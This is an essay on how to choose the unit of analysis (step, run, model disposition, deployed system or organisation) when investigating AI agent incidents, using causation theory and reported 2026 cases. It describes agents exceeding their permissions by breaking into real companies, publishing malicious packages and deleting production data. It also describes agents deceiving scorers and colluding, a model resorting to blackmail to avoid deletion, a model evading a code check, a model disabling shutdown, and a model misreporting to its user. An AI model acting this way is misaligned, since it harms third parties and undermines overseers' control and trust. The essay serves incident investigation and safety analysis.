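# Choosing the unit of analysis when reviewing an AI system's conduct after an incident

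## What can be examined after an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's conduct causes harm or goes beyond what its developer, user or deployer (the organisation that puts it to work) allowed. For example, a coding assistant may erase a customer's files, or a model under test may break into a company that has no part in the test. To find out why an incident happened, a reviewer must first decide what to examine as the cause: a single step, the full sequence of steps, the interaction between several systems, the model, its training, the software around it, or the organisation in charge.

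Official definitions of an incident are mostly narrower. In *Name it to tame it*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "incident" only for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, a breach of rights or damage to property, and "hazard" for events that are only potentially harmful. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use. The European Union's AI Act is also based on actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near misses. SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, combines the two approaches. Most of its "critical safety incidents" require death, injury or other harm, but they also include a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, even if no harm follows.

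The wide sense is the useful one for a reviewer. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that year's incidents, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. An agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The harm would have been far greater if the maintainer had agreed, but the reviewer's question about the agent would have been the same.

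### Unit of analysis and unit of observation

A reviewer has to choose a unit of analysis and a unit of observation, two terms from research methods. The unit of analysis is what the review draws its causal conclusion about, and the unit of observation is what someone recorded or counted. *Unit of analysis and unit of observation* (DeCarlo, 2018), a textbook chapter for social work students, ties the unit of analysis to the research question and the unit of observation to the method of collecting data. For example, if a researcher reads policy documents to learn how colleges deal with students' addiction to gadgets, the documents are the unit of observation and the colleges are the unit of analysis.

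In most AI reviews, the reviewer observes one thing and draws conclusions about another, because computers record small events and people ask about large things. A reviewer reads log entries and concludes something about a model. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched roughly 141,000 records of security tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and in September 2026 it published an assessment of the models.

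Many observations can come from very few cases. *Units of observation and units of analysis*, a page from a statistics textbook, gives the example of a researcher who compares 100 hairs from one blond man with 100 hairs from one brunet man. The researcher has 200 measurements but a sample of only two men, because the hairs on one head share the same shampoo, sunlight and genes. Similarly, log entries from a single piece of work by an AI agent follow from the same instructions and the same early mistakes, so 400 of them are still one example of how the model behaves.

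DeCarlo also names two errors that come from mixing up levels. Reductionism is drawing a conclusion about something large from data about something smaller, as when a reviewer reads one bad episode and declares the model reckless. The ecological fallacy is the reverse, as when a reviewer uses a model's known failure rate to explain why it failed in a particular case. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) studies one agent that installed software without permission and then sought wider privileges. It claims only to establish that sequence of events, and says it does not show how often such things happen or whether another model would have done the same.

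### The parts of an AI agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot delete a file or send an email on its own. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to software that acts on its output, called a scaffold or harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together.

Tools and the system prompt also shape what the agent does. Tools, such as a browser, a command line, a database connection or a bank account, let the agent affect things outside the model. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the developer or deployer places before every task. Small changes to it can matter a great deal. In May 2025, a modified system prompt led xAI's Grok chatbot to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis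 for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites this case and sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

An agent works in a loop:

1. The scaffold assembles the context, which is the text that the model actually receives at that step. It usually holds the system prompt, the user's request, earlier steps and the latest tool outputs.
2. The model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action.
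3. The model asks for an action, usually a call to a tool.
4. The scaffold carries out the call and puts the result, or part of it, into the next context.

A run is one continuous execution of this loop on one task, from the first input to the end. The transcript is the stored record of the run. It contains the inputs, actions and tool outputs, as well as the reasoning text if the developer keeps it.

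A reviewer can be wrong about what each of these shows. The context may lack information that was present in the outside world. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not receive all the terminal's error messages. The chain of thought may not reflect the process that produced the action. The transcript may include a claim that is false. In Anthropic's example, it contains the sentence "Your flight has been booked", but the airline's database has no reservation.

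The same agent may also succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Reviewers therefore cannot infer a model's disposition, meaning its tendency to behave in a certain way across many runs and situations, from a single transcript.

### The candidate units

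The unit of analysis can be any of eight things, from a single sentence to a company. Each is illustrated below with a finding from the 2026 incidents in Lemieux and Abouzeid's study.

| Unit of analysis | What a finding about it looks like |
|---|---|
| A sentence of reasoning | The agent reasoned that because it could reach a company's system, it was allowed to enter it. |
| An action | The agent published a malicious software package, and 15 systems installed it. |
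| A run | Each time one route closed, the agent looked for another, and it went further out of bounds as it did so. |
| A group of interacting agents | One agent declined a task in a shared notebook, and later agents that used the notebook declined too. |
| The model's disposition | In repeat tests one model acted harmfully in about 80% of runs, and newer models in about 30%. |
| The training process | Training may have given higher reward to deceptive answers, which would explain why the model wrote instructions to conceal mistakes. |
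| The deployed system, with its permissions and safeguards | The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. |
| The organisation | The company tested its models without the safeguards that it builds into its products. |

Some adjacent items on this list are easy to confuse. A finding about an action identifies what did the damage, while a finding about a run explains how the agent came to take that action. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security test for agents, scores the whole run because an agent can avoid harm without recognising an attack, or recognise the attack and still cause damage. A reviewer can't tell which happened from the final reply or a single tool call. Disposition, which is how a model tends to behave, is also distinct from training, which is how it came to behave that way. A reviewer can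 measure the tendency without knowing where it came from. In the training example, the link to reward is a hypothesis of the developer, OpenAI.

A group of agents needs to be a separate unit of analysis because agents can pass material to one another. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents. The refusals in the notebook went unnoticed for three days because the usual measurements looked normal.

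*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) uses fewer levels, with only four: individual, social interaction, structural and systemic. The exact number matters little, because the units nest inside one another and one event can produce findings at most of them.

The findings above on reasoning, action, run, disposition, deployed system and organisation all concern the same four Anthropic incidents, in which Claude models attempting hacking exercises built by an outside partner reached real companies instead. In the worst incident, the model tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a disposable email service, published the malicious package, and used credentials leaked from one of the 15 systems to enter a security firm's database.

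Anthropic's account of the cause moved from one unit to another within six weeks. In its July report, as quoted by Lemieux and Abouzeid, Anthropic blamed the harness and its own operations more than it blamed a "model alignment failure". One of its reasons was that Claude had written that it was in a simulation. The report also noted that the deployed system lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring, though the models had their safety training. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* named a failure of operational security and two faults in the model, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The September assessment then concluded that the models' reasoning about a simulation had been biased, though nobody had changed their mind about which models did what.

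### An invented case

In this invented case, a company keeps its customer records in a live database, called production, and tries out changes on a separate copy, called staging. Someone at the company tells a coding agent to delete unused test data.

- At step 14 the agent looks up a table. The scaffold cuts the long tool output short, and the label "production" is in the part that goes missing.
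- At step 37 the agent writes in its chain of thought that this is the staging copy.
- At step 41 it deletes the table, which is the live customer table.
- The agent's credentials allowed the deletion, and nobody had to confirm it.

Five reviewers could each name a different cause. One reads the agent's reasoning and blames step 37, where the agent stated as fact something it had not checked. The engineer who maintains the scaffold points to step 14 and the lost label. A security specialist blames the credentials, since an agent clearing out test data did not need permission to delete live tables. A researcher runs the same model on several hundred similar tasks, finds that it often fills gaps with guesses and then acts on them, and blames that disposition. The fifth reviewer, who works for the company's board, blames management for allowing an agent to work on live systems without requiring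 a person to approve deletions.

All five can be right, because none of the claims excludes the others. Several conditions together led to the deletion, and removing any one of them might have saved the table. However, some of the claims are better supported than others. With narrower credentials, the call would certainly have failed. With the full output in its context, the agent might still have overlooked the label, and an employee asked to confirm the deletion might have clicked "yes" without looking. The claim about disposition draws on several hundred other runs and could not have come from this transcript. The engineer and the security specialist chose the same unit, the deployed system, and still found different causes in it.

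In a very similar incident on 24 April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the firm's cloud provider. The agent's own later account, which appears in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), puts the fault in its reasoning, because it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* focuses on the deployed system, where an access token meant for a limited job carried broad permissions, no confirmation step existed, and the backups sat on the same volume as the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the entire industry for connecting agents to live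 systems faster than it makes those connections safe.

The reports disagree about the task. Business Today reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to clean up unused resources, but according to the agent's account in the same article, nobody asked for any deletion. No one disputes that the agent made the call. Lemieux and Abouzeid find the same imbalance across the incidents of 2026. Of the 16 entries in their table, some of which cover several incidents, they rate their confidence that an AI agent carried out the actions as high in 13. They rate their confidence in the stated reason as high in only one, a set of economic experiments on pricing.

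## How the question decides the unit

The five people who reviewed the customer table's deletion named different causes because each had answered a different question. "Why did it happen?" can mean several things, depending on what the reviewer compares the event with. That comparison usually determines the unit of analysis.

### Why this rather than what?

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen developed this idea in *The Scientific Image* (1980), with examples such as the question of why Adam ate the apple. Someone asking this may want to know why Adam ate it and not someone else, why he ate the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of leaving it alone. Each version needs a different answer. For van Fraassen, a why-question has three parts: the fact to explain, the set of alternatives it belongs to (the contrast class), and a standard for what kind of reason counts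 as an answer. Two people can agree on the fact and the alternatives but still want different answers, if one is looking for a mechanism and the other for a breach of duty.

Van Fraassen borrows another example, a road death, from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A doctor attributes the death to heavy bleeding, a lawyer to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the bend. They are explaining the same death but examining different things, such as the body for the doctor and the road for the planner.

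In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton added a rule for finding the answer. He calls the event that happened the fact, and the alternative the foil. To explain why the fact occurred rather than the foil, one has to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Lipton calls this the Difference Condition. His example is paresis, a late complication of syphilis that most people with syphilis never develop. If Jones has paresis and Smith does not, Jones's syphilis explains the difference if Smith never had syphilis, but not if he did.

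In the database case, different foils lead to different units:

- Why did the agent delete the live table rather than a test table? The scaffold cut off the label and the agent guessed, so the unit is the run.
- Why did the deletion succeed rather than fail with an error? The credentials allowed it, so the unit is the deployed system.
- Why did this agent act on a guess, when a more careful one would have checked? The unit is the model's disposition.
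- Why did nobody see the command before it took effect, when other firms require a person's approval? The unit is the organisation.

A reviewer who applies the Difference Condition will also miss any fault that the bad run shares with the good one, and these usually include faults in permissions, approvals and training. Suppose the same agent had cleared out test data a week earlier, with the same credentials, and nothing had gone wrong. A reviewer who compares the two runs will find the missing label, because it differs between them, but not the credentials, which were too broad on both days.

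An explanation can also be right for one contrast and wrong for another. In July 2026 The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face aimed to steal the solutions to a security test. That could explain why the agents cheated rather than worked through the tasks. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, later investigated and found that the agents could produce an answer to any task within hours of making contact with one another. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, the agents put nearly all of their later effort into convincing the automated scorer that they had earned those answers legitimately. Their belief about the scorer, rather than an aim to steal answers, therefore explains why they attacked Hugging Face instead of handing in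 what they had.

One experiment can raise two questions about the same behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and could blackmail someone. The model resorted to blackmail in 86% of cases when the prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% of cases without that instruction. The instruction explains why the rate was 86% rather than 18%, which is a finding about the deployed system. It can't explain why the rate was 18% rather than zero, because the instruction was absent in those cases. To explain that, a reviewer has to examine the rest of the prompt and the model's disposition.

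### Testing whether something was a cause

A contrast helps a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer still needs a way to check whether a candidate was a cause. The usual check is what lawyers call the but-for test: a candidate was a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. David Lewis built a philosophical theory on the same idea in *Causation* (1973). In the database case, the broad credentials pass this test, but the missing label passes only if the agent would have noticed a label.

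The test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose two agents had sent the same command to delete a table at the same moment. If either agent had been absent, the other would still have deleted the table. Neither agent passes the test, so the deletion seems to have no cause. This problem matters more as the number of agents grows. If hundreds of agents are working on the same attack, removing any one of them would often not change the result.

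Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). They describe a situation as a set of variables, such as "the first agent sent the command", with equations for how the variables affect one another. They then allow the reviewer to change other variables before applying the but-for test. The central condition is that there must be some change for which the following holds:

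[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

X is the candidate cause, and x′ is a value it did not have. W stands for other variables, which the reviewer sets to the values w. The harm is φ, and ¬φ means that it does not occur. For the two agents, X is the first agent's command and W is the second agent's. The reviewer sets the second command to "not sent", then removes the first, and the table survives. The first command is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

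Without a further condition, far too much would count as a cause. Suppose a third agent only read the table. The table survives if that agent doesn't read it and nobody sends a deletion command, so the reading would count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore also require the harm to return when the reviewer restores X to its actual value and leaves W changed. The table is still there when the reviewer restores the reading, so the reading was not a cause. The table is gone when the reviewer restores the first agent's command, so that command meets the condition.

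Halpern tightened the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern–Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which lets the reviewer hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The cause is then the two commands together, and each command alone is only part of it. For an incident review, this amounts to changing the unit of analysis from the single agent to the group.

The repaired test also works when a backup cause arrives too late. If the second agent sends its command a minute after the first, the table is already gone. Under the simple but-for test, the first agent did not cause the loss, because the table would have been lost a minute later anyway. Under either version of the definition, the reviewer can hold fixed the fact that the second command deleted nothing. The table then survives without the first command, so the first agent caused the loss and the second did not.

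All of these verdicts depend on which variables the reviewer includes. If a model of the incident has variables for the agent's steps but none for its permissions, no test applied to that model can identify the permissions as a cause.

### Choosing among many causes

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. The company would not have lost its table if it had never bought a database or had never been founded. Investigators in every field need a stop rule, which tells them how far back to trace causes, but even among nearby causes people usually single out one and treat the rest as background.

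Germund Hesslow examined this habit in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988). Philosophers had proposed many rules for it, such as choosing the unusual condition, the most recent one, the one someone could control, or the one someone deserves blame for. Hesslow argued that these rules mostly amount to choosing what to compare the event with. An investigator who compares a barn fire with the same barn a day earlier will identify the dropped cigarette as the cause, while one who compares it with a concrete barn where someone also dropped a cigarette will identify the straw and timber.

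In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue that when people choose the comparison, they mainly consider alternatives in which something abnormal had been normal. They described to volunteers a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire is not. When both touched it, the volunteers tended to name the red wire as the cause, although both were necessary. No one blames a wire, so the effect can't come from moral judgement alone. What counts as abnormal includes what is statistically rare and what fails to work as designed, as well as what breaks a rule.

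Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because something abnormal is often a good thing to correct, but it also has a drawback in incident reviews. If the company in the database case had a rule that a person must approve every deletion, and someone had switched the approval off, most readers would name that as the cause. If the company never had such a rule, most readers would overlook the missing approval and notice the agent's guess instead. A company with weaker rules is therefore less likely to appear as the cause of its own incidents, unless the reviewer compares it with a company that has better ones.

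Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two experts whose views of the same incidents are compatible but imply different units of analysis. Mitchell points out that people built the agents to find security flaws and placed them in faulty or permissive environments, and warns that talk of AI "going rogue" hides those decisions. Mitchell is comparing the incidents with what would have happened if people had set up the tests differently, so the unit is the organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research company Apollo Research, is concerned that agents from several developers repeatedly took routes that their operators had not authorised. Hobbhahn is comparing these agents with ones that stay within their limits, so the unit is the agents' disposition.

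### How much to include in the cause

After choosing a cause, the reviewer has to decide how broadly to describe it. Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) offers a test called proportionality, which favours the description that includes what made a difference and nothing else. Yablo imagines a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because it was scarlet" is too narrow an explanation, as the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and "because it was coloured" is too broad, as the pigeon would have ignored blue. The proportional explanation is "because it was red".

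In *Causation in Biology* (2010), James Woodward restates the test in terms of changes someone could make to the cause. He asks for a description that conveys which of these changes would alter the effect and omits distinctions that make no difference to it.

In the database case, "the agent wrote that this was the staging copy" is too narrow, because other words with the same meaning would have led to the same deletion. "The company used an AI agent" is too broad, because many agents do this kind of work without deleting live tables. "The agent acted on an unchecked guess about which copy it was using" fits better. It covers the guess at step 37, the deletion at step 41 and the lack of any check in between, so the proper unit is that stretch of the run rather than one sentence of reasoning.

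The unit depends just as much on how the harm is described. If the harm is that the live table disappeared, the agent's guess and its credentials may be enough to explain it. If the harm is that the company lost its customer records for good, the explanation must also include the lack of a usable backup, so the unit grows from the run to the deployed system.

A single action is sometimes too small a unit, even when every action is on record. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, discusses a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted 1,206 records about executives, invented four thousand user records, and wrongly told its user that the lost data could not be recovered. Huang argues that users authorise a task, the software checks individual operations, and the harm appears only in the overall outcome. A log could show 47 approvals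 without showing where the approved steps were leading. A reviewer who looks for one bad step in such a case may not find it, because the harm came from the sequence.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argue in *Against Proportionality* (2012) that a causal claim can be true without being proportional, as when the scarlet colour causes the pigeon to peck. On their view, a reviewer can use the proportionality test to choose between true findings, but not to call a narrower or broader finding false. The choice still matters in practice, because an engineer who takes the narrow finding literally might block one phrase and leave the agent free to guess in other words.

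### This event and events of its kind

A single-case claim is about what caused a particular event, and a general claim is about what tends to cause events of that kind. An event can cause an outcome that events of its kind usually make less likely. Patrick Suppes's *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1970) includes an example from Deborah Rosen in which a golfer's ball hits a tree branch and bounces into the hole. Hitting a branch generally makes a ball less likely to go in, but here it caused the ball to go in. Ellery Eells, in *Probabilistic Causality* (1991), treats the two kinds of claim as separate relations that need separate theories.

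The missing label in the database case may be like the branch. Scaffolds shorten long outputs because too much text can overload a model's context and lead to mistakes. Shortening may prevent more errors than it causes, even though it contributed to this one. Removing it could fix the cause of this deletion but make other failures more common.

A general claim can also be well supported while the particular case remains open. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes tests in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a type checker (a tool that looks for a common kind of programming error) and then save a file. Many existing errors blocked the save. In 13% of runs the model found a way around the check instead of fixing the errors, and in its reasoning it often remarked that the fixes would be a lot of work. It took this shortcut less often when the investigators reduced the number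 of errors. This supports the general claim that the amount of work influences the model, but doesn't show that it was decisive in any one run. Later reruns can estimate such an influence, but only as a rate.

Reviewers also need to distinguish knowing violations from mistakes. The essay uses "mistake" for harm that a system causes without realising it, and "misalignment" for cases in which the system knowingly violated the user's intent. It lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have less sinister explanations. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, but stopped disabling it once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths. A reviewer could not have told from the original action alone whether the models were protecting themselves or confused about their instructions.

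### Six questions for a review

The table applies these distinctions to six questions that people commonly ask after an incident.

| Question | Contrast | Unit of analysis | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | These events, rather than others that would have left the same damage | The actions, in order | Transcripts, and logs from the affected systems |
| Why this time? | This run, rather than a similar run that ended well | The run | The context at each step, and a comparable run |
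| Would it happen again? | A regular tendency, rather than a rare accident | The model's disposition | Many runs on the same task and on similar ones |
| Which change would prevent it? | The system as it was, rather than with one part changed | The deployed system, or the training process | Settings and permissions, and a test of the change |
| Who should answer for it? | What people did, rather than what their duties required | The organisation | Policies, approvals, earlier warnings and interviews |
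| Is it part of a pattern? | A behaviour found across many models, rather than in one | Disposition, compared across models and developers | Records of many incidents, described on the same scales |

In the invented case, a reviewer can answer "what happened?" almost completely from the transcript and the database logs. The same records partly answer "why this time?", because they show both the missing label and the guess. The several hundred test runs provide evidence on "would it happen again?", but not on whether the company's managers ignored a warning.

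Answering "What happened?" requires the least information about the system, and a reviewer can sometimes do it without knowing whose system it was. One report in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection about agents' activity on the public internet, describes a series of searches through five archives of historical newspapers and lists both the model and its operator as unknown. A reviewer would need to identify the model to measure its disposition, and the operator to examine the organisation.

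The question about prevention depends on the question about disposition. If a model deletes monitoring code because it is confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. If the model is deliberately evading its overseers, it will get around the filter. A reviewer who tests the filter only on cases of confusion will therefore overestimate how much it prevents.

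Responsibility can depend on facts that don't involve the agent. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending broke into a website for Australian Medicare statistics. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that the Australian government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it. The agent's transcripts could not explain that delay, because the agent had no part in it. Responsibility for the break-in itself is harder to divide. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that people set an agent's goals and provide its means, while the agent decides how to reach them.

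To judge whether incidents form a pattern, a reviewer needs a common way of describing them. METR (2026) places incidents on two scales: overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond the limits its user intended, and deceptiveness, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. With these scales, a reviewer can compare a new incident with earlier ones even if the tasks were very different. According to The Decoder, METR's report includes 44 incidents from several leading developers. That count does not show how often such incidents happen, since it comes without the number of runs in which they could have happened.

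### METR's questions after an incident

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to METR's *Updates* page, the post outlines the questions a thorough outside investigation should answer, the access it might need, and how investigators should share their findings.

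The Decoder reports that METR separates questions about the scope and character of the misbehaviour from questions about its root cause. The table assigns the questions to units and shows which kinds of access from METR's list would help answer each.

| METR's question | Unit of analysis | Access that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Which models were involved, in what conditions, and with which safeguards? | The deployed system | Transcripts, environments and interviews with staff |
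| How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident? | The run | Complete transcripts |
| Did the agent take active steps to deceive people? | The action, read as part of its run | Complete transcripts |
| Did different instances of a model collude? | The group of agents | Transcripts of every agent involved |
| Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances? | The model's disposition | Permission to run the models in similar situations |
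| Did particular parts of training reinforce the behaviour? | The training process | Searches of the training data, and retraining with parts removed |
| Did the behaviour emerge suddenly or unexpectedly? | Disposition, followed through training | Searches of the training data |
| Would the developer's planned countermeasures address the root causes? | The deployed system or the training process | Permission to run the models with the changes in place |

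The first group includes both single-case and general questions. An investigator can trace how the agent's reasoning developed if the developer kept the reasoning text. No transcript can settle whether the agent would have gone further, because that question concerns events that never occurred. An investigator who has only the transcripts can therefore answer most of the questions in the first group and still know little about the model's disposition, which is the subject of METR's title.

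METR mostly uses "root cause" to mean training. Training answers one particular question, which is why this model behaved as it did when a model with different training would not have. That doesn't make it deeper or more real than the other causes, though the phrase suggests it does. The proposed retraining experiments, known as ablations, are a but-for test in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour goes away. This test has the weakness described above. If two parts of the data are each enough to produce the behaviour, removing either one alone will change nothing, and researchers could wrongly rule out both.

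None of the METR questions that The Decoder reports takes the organisation as its unit. METR does want investigators to interview staff, but for evidence about the models. Investigators would not have to find out why managers allowed a test to go ahead, or why, as The Decoder reports, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. This is reasonable for a proposal about propensities, but a review based on METR's questions alone would leave "who should answer for it?" open.

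METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower early investigations that establish basic facts. An early report can cover actions and runs as soon as investigators have the records, but findings about disposition and training have to wait for new experiments.

### Who chooses the question

If the question decides the unit, whoever chooses the question also seems to choose the culprit. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why people worry about this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the period in scope to 7 to 13 July and allowed METR to answer only seven questions. According to beSpacific (2026), which reprints the opening of METR's report, the scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's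 own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months by the time they reached Hugging Face.

Within those limits, the investigators could say a great deal about how the agents behaved as a group, but little about training or about OpenAI as an organisation. Such a report can be accurate in every statement and still direct attention towards the agents and away from the company. OpenAI did publish its own account of the full two months, but it was less detailed than METR's, and the company was writing about itself.

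Whoever sets the question can choose which true cause gets attention and leave others unexamined, but can't turn something that made no difference into a cause. Once the contrast is fixed, the facts determine the answer. Someone who asks why the deletion succeeded rather than failed will arrive at the credentials, even if that is inconvenient. The objection therefore goes too far if it means that the person who sets the question can get any answer.

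A review can limit this power by asking several questions and declaring them in advance. Before reading the transcripts, the reviewers write down each question with its contrast, its unit and the evidence required to answer it. They publish the list with their findings, including the questions they could not answer. Medical researchers similarly register their trials so that nobody can quietly drop a measure after seeing the results. In the database case, a reviewer who works for the agent's developer might prefer to ask only why the deletion succeeded, since the answer is the customer's credentials. If the list also includes whether it would happen again, the reviewers have to report the model's habit of guessing.

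A company that writes the questions for its own review can leave out its own conduct even if it declares them before the review begins, although readers can at least see the gap. It is harder for the company to shape a list written by outsiders, but they need access to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement is voluntary, and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate.

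Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want to take that control away from the companies. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents and can compel witnesses and documents. Such a body could examine the organisation's role without its permission. However, Arnold and Llerena would confine each investigation to the incident that triggered it. For the Hugging Face attack, someone would still have to decide whether the incident began on 7 July, two months before that, or during training.

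## Drawing boundaries and counting cases

After choosing a unit of analysis, a reviewer has to decide where each unit begins and ends. For the Hugging Face attack, for example, a reviewer could place the start on 7 July, two months earlier or during training. These decisions affect which causes the reviewer can find and how many cases there are to count.

Most of them arise in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test mentioned earlier, in which a software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

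### When an incident begins and ends

AISI dates the behaviour to between 25 and 28 July 2026. Reviewers who start at 25 July will mostly find causes in the agents, but if they start earlier they will also find one in the institute. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open network and the missing filters. He was judging how AISI set up the test, so his comment makes sense only if the incident includes the set-up.

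The choice of end point also matters. The behaviour AISI discovered on 28 July had started three days earlier. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the discovery, so an incident that ends there looks well contained, but what the agents left on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, stayed there until AISI and GitHub removed it. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, and the company found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The agent worked for at most 34 hours, but if the incident lasts until its discovery, it covers about seven months, and nearly all of that time concerns Anthropic's monitoring rather than Claude.

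Where a reviewer starts reading within a single run can change the finding about the model. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic reproduced its model's most serious AISI run. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of attempts, and once an attack was under way, it stopped spontaneously in only 2%. A reviewer would learn how readily the model attacks by starting just before the decision to attack, but how rarely it gives up by starting just after. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), adds that the further Mythos 5 got into the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. An extract from the last hours would therefore make the model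 look more certain of this than it had been at the start.

### Resumed runs and sub-agents

When a long run nearly fills the agent's context, the scaffold replaces the earlier text with a summary and the agent carries on. This is called compaction. AISI's most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to the timeline Willison describes, and Radar Digital reports that the attack unfolded over nine compaction cycles. AISI still counts it as one run. If each cycle counted separately, this run would count as nine affected runs, and the total of 122 would rise, most of all for the models that work longest.

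This counts as one run because the task and the agent's plans carried over in the summaries. But to explain a particular step, a reviewer has to treat each cycle separately, since the model no longer had the original text. If a summary left out a warning, the model's later steps do not show that it ignored the warning.

A reset, in which an operator restores the environment and starts the agent again with only its original instructions, begins a new run because nothing carries over. If a new agent starts with an empty context but finds files or notes that the previous one left behind, that is also a new run, but it is not independent of the first.

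A main agent can also start sub-agents, each of which handles part of the task in its own context. Suppose the main agent in the database case had given the deletion to a sub-agent, along with an unchecked list of tables. The sub-agent's transcript would contain no obvious mistake, because it deleted exactly what was on the list. The main agent's transcript would contain the list but not the deletion. Only a reviewer who treats the two transcripts as one run can see how the unchecked list led to the loss.

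The choice of boundary also affects the count. If a main agent starts 20 sub-agents and three of them break the rules, a reviewer could report one affected run out of one, or three out of 21. The second figure treats 21 parts of one job as 21 separate tests, so it is less precise than it looks. A sub-agent counts as part of its parent's run as long as the parent sets its tasks and uses its results. A sub-agent that follows instructions from elsewhere, such as text that an attacker has hidden on a web page, needs a separate finding. The reviewer needs the sub-agents' records in either case, and Anthropic included them when it widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

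### Agents that communicate

Agents in separate runs can influence one another. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used them. However, four Mythos 5 runs arrived at the same kind of unsanctioned action independently, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

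Those four runs are four pieces of evidence about the model's disposition. The runs that used an earlier agent's material are weaker evidence, because those agents might have stayed within their limits without it. The reviewer has to examine the group to explain what they did. But the first agent acted before the others found its messages, so its run still counts as separate evidence about the model.

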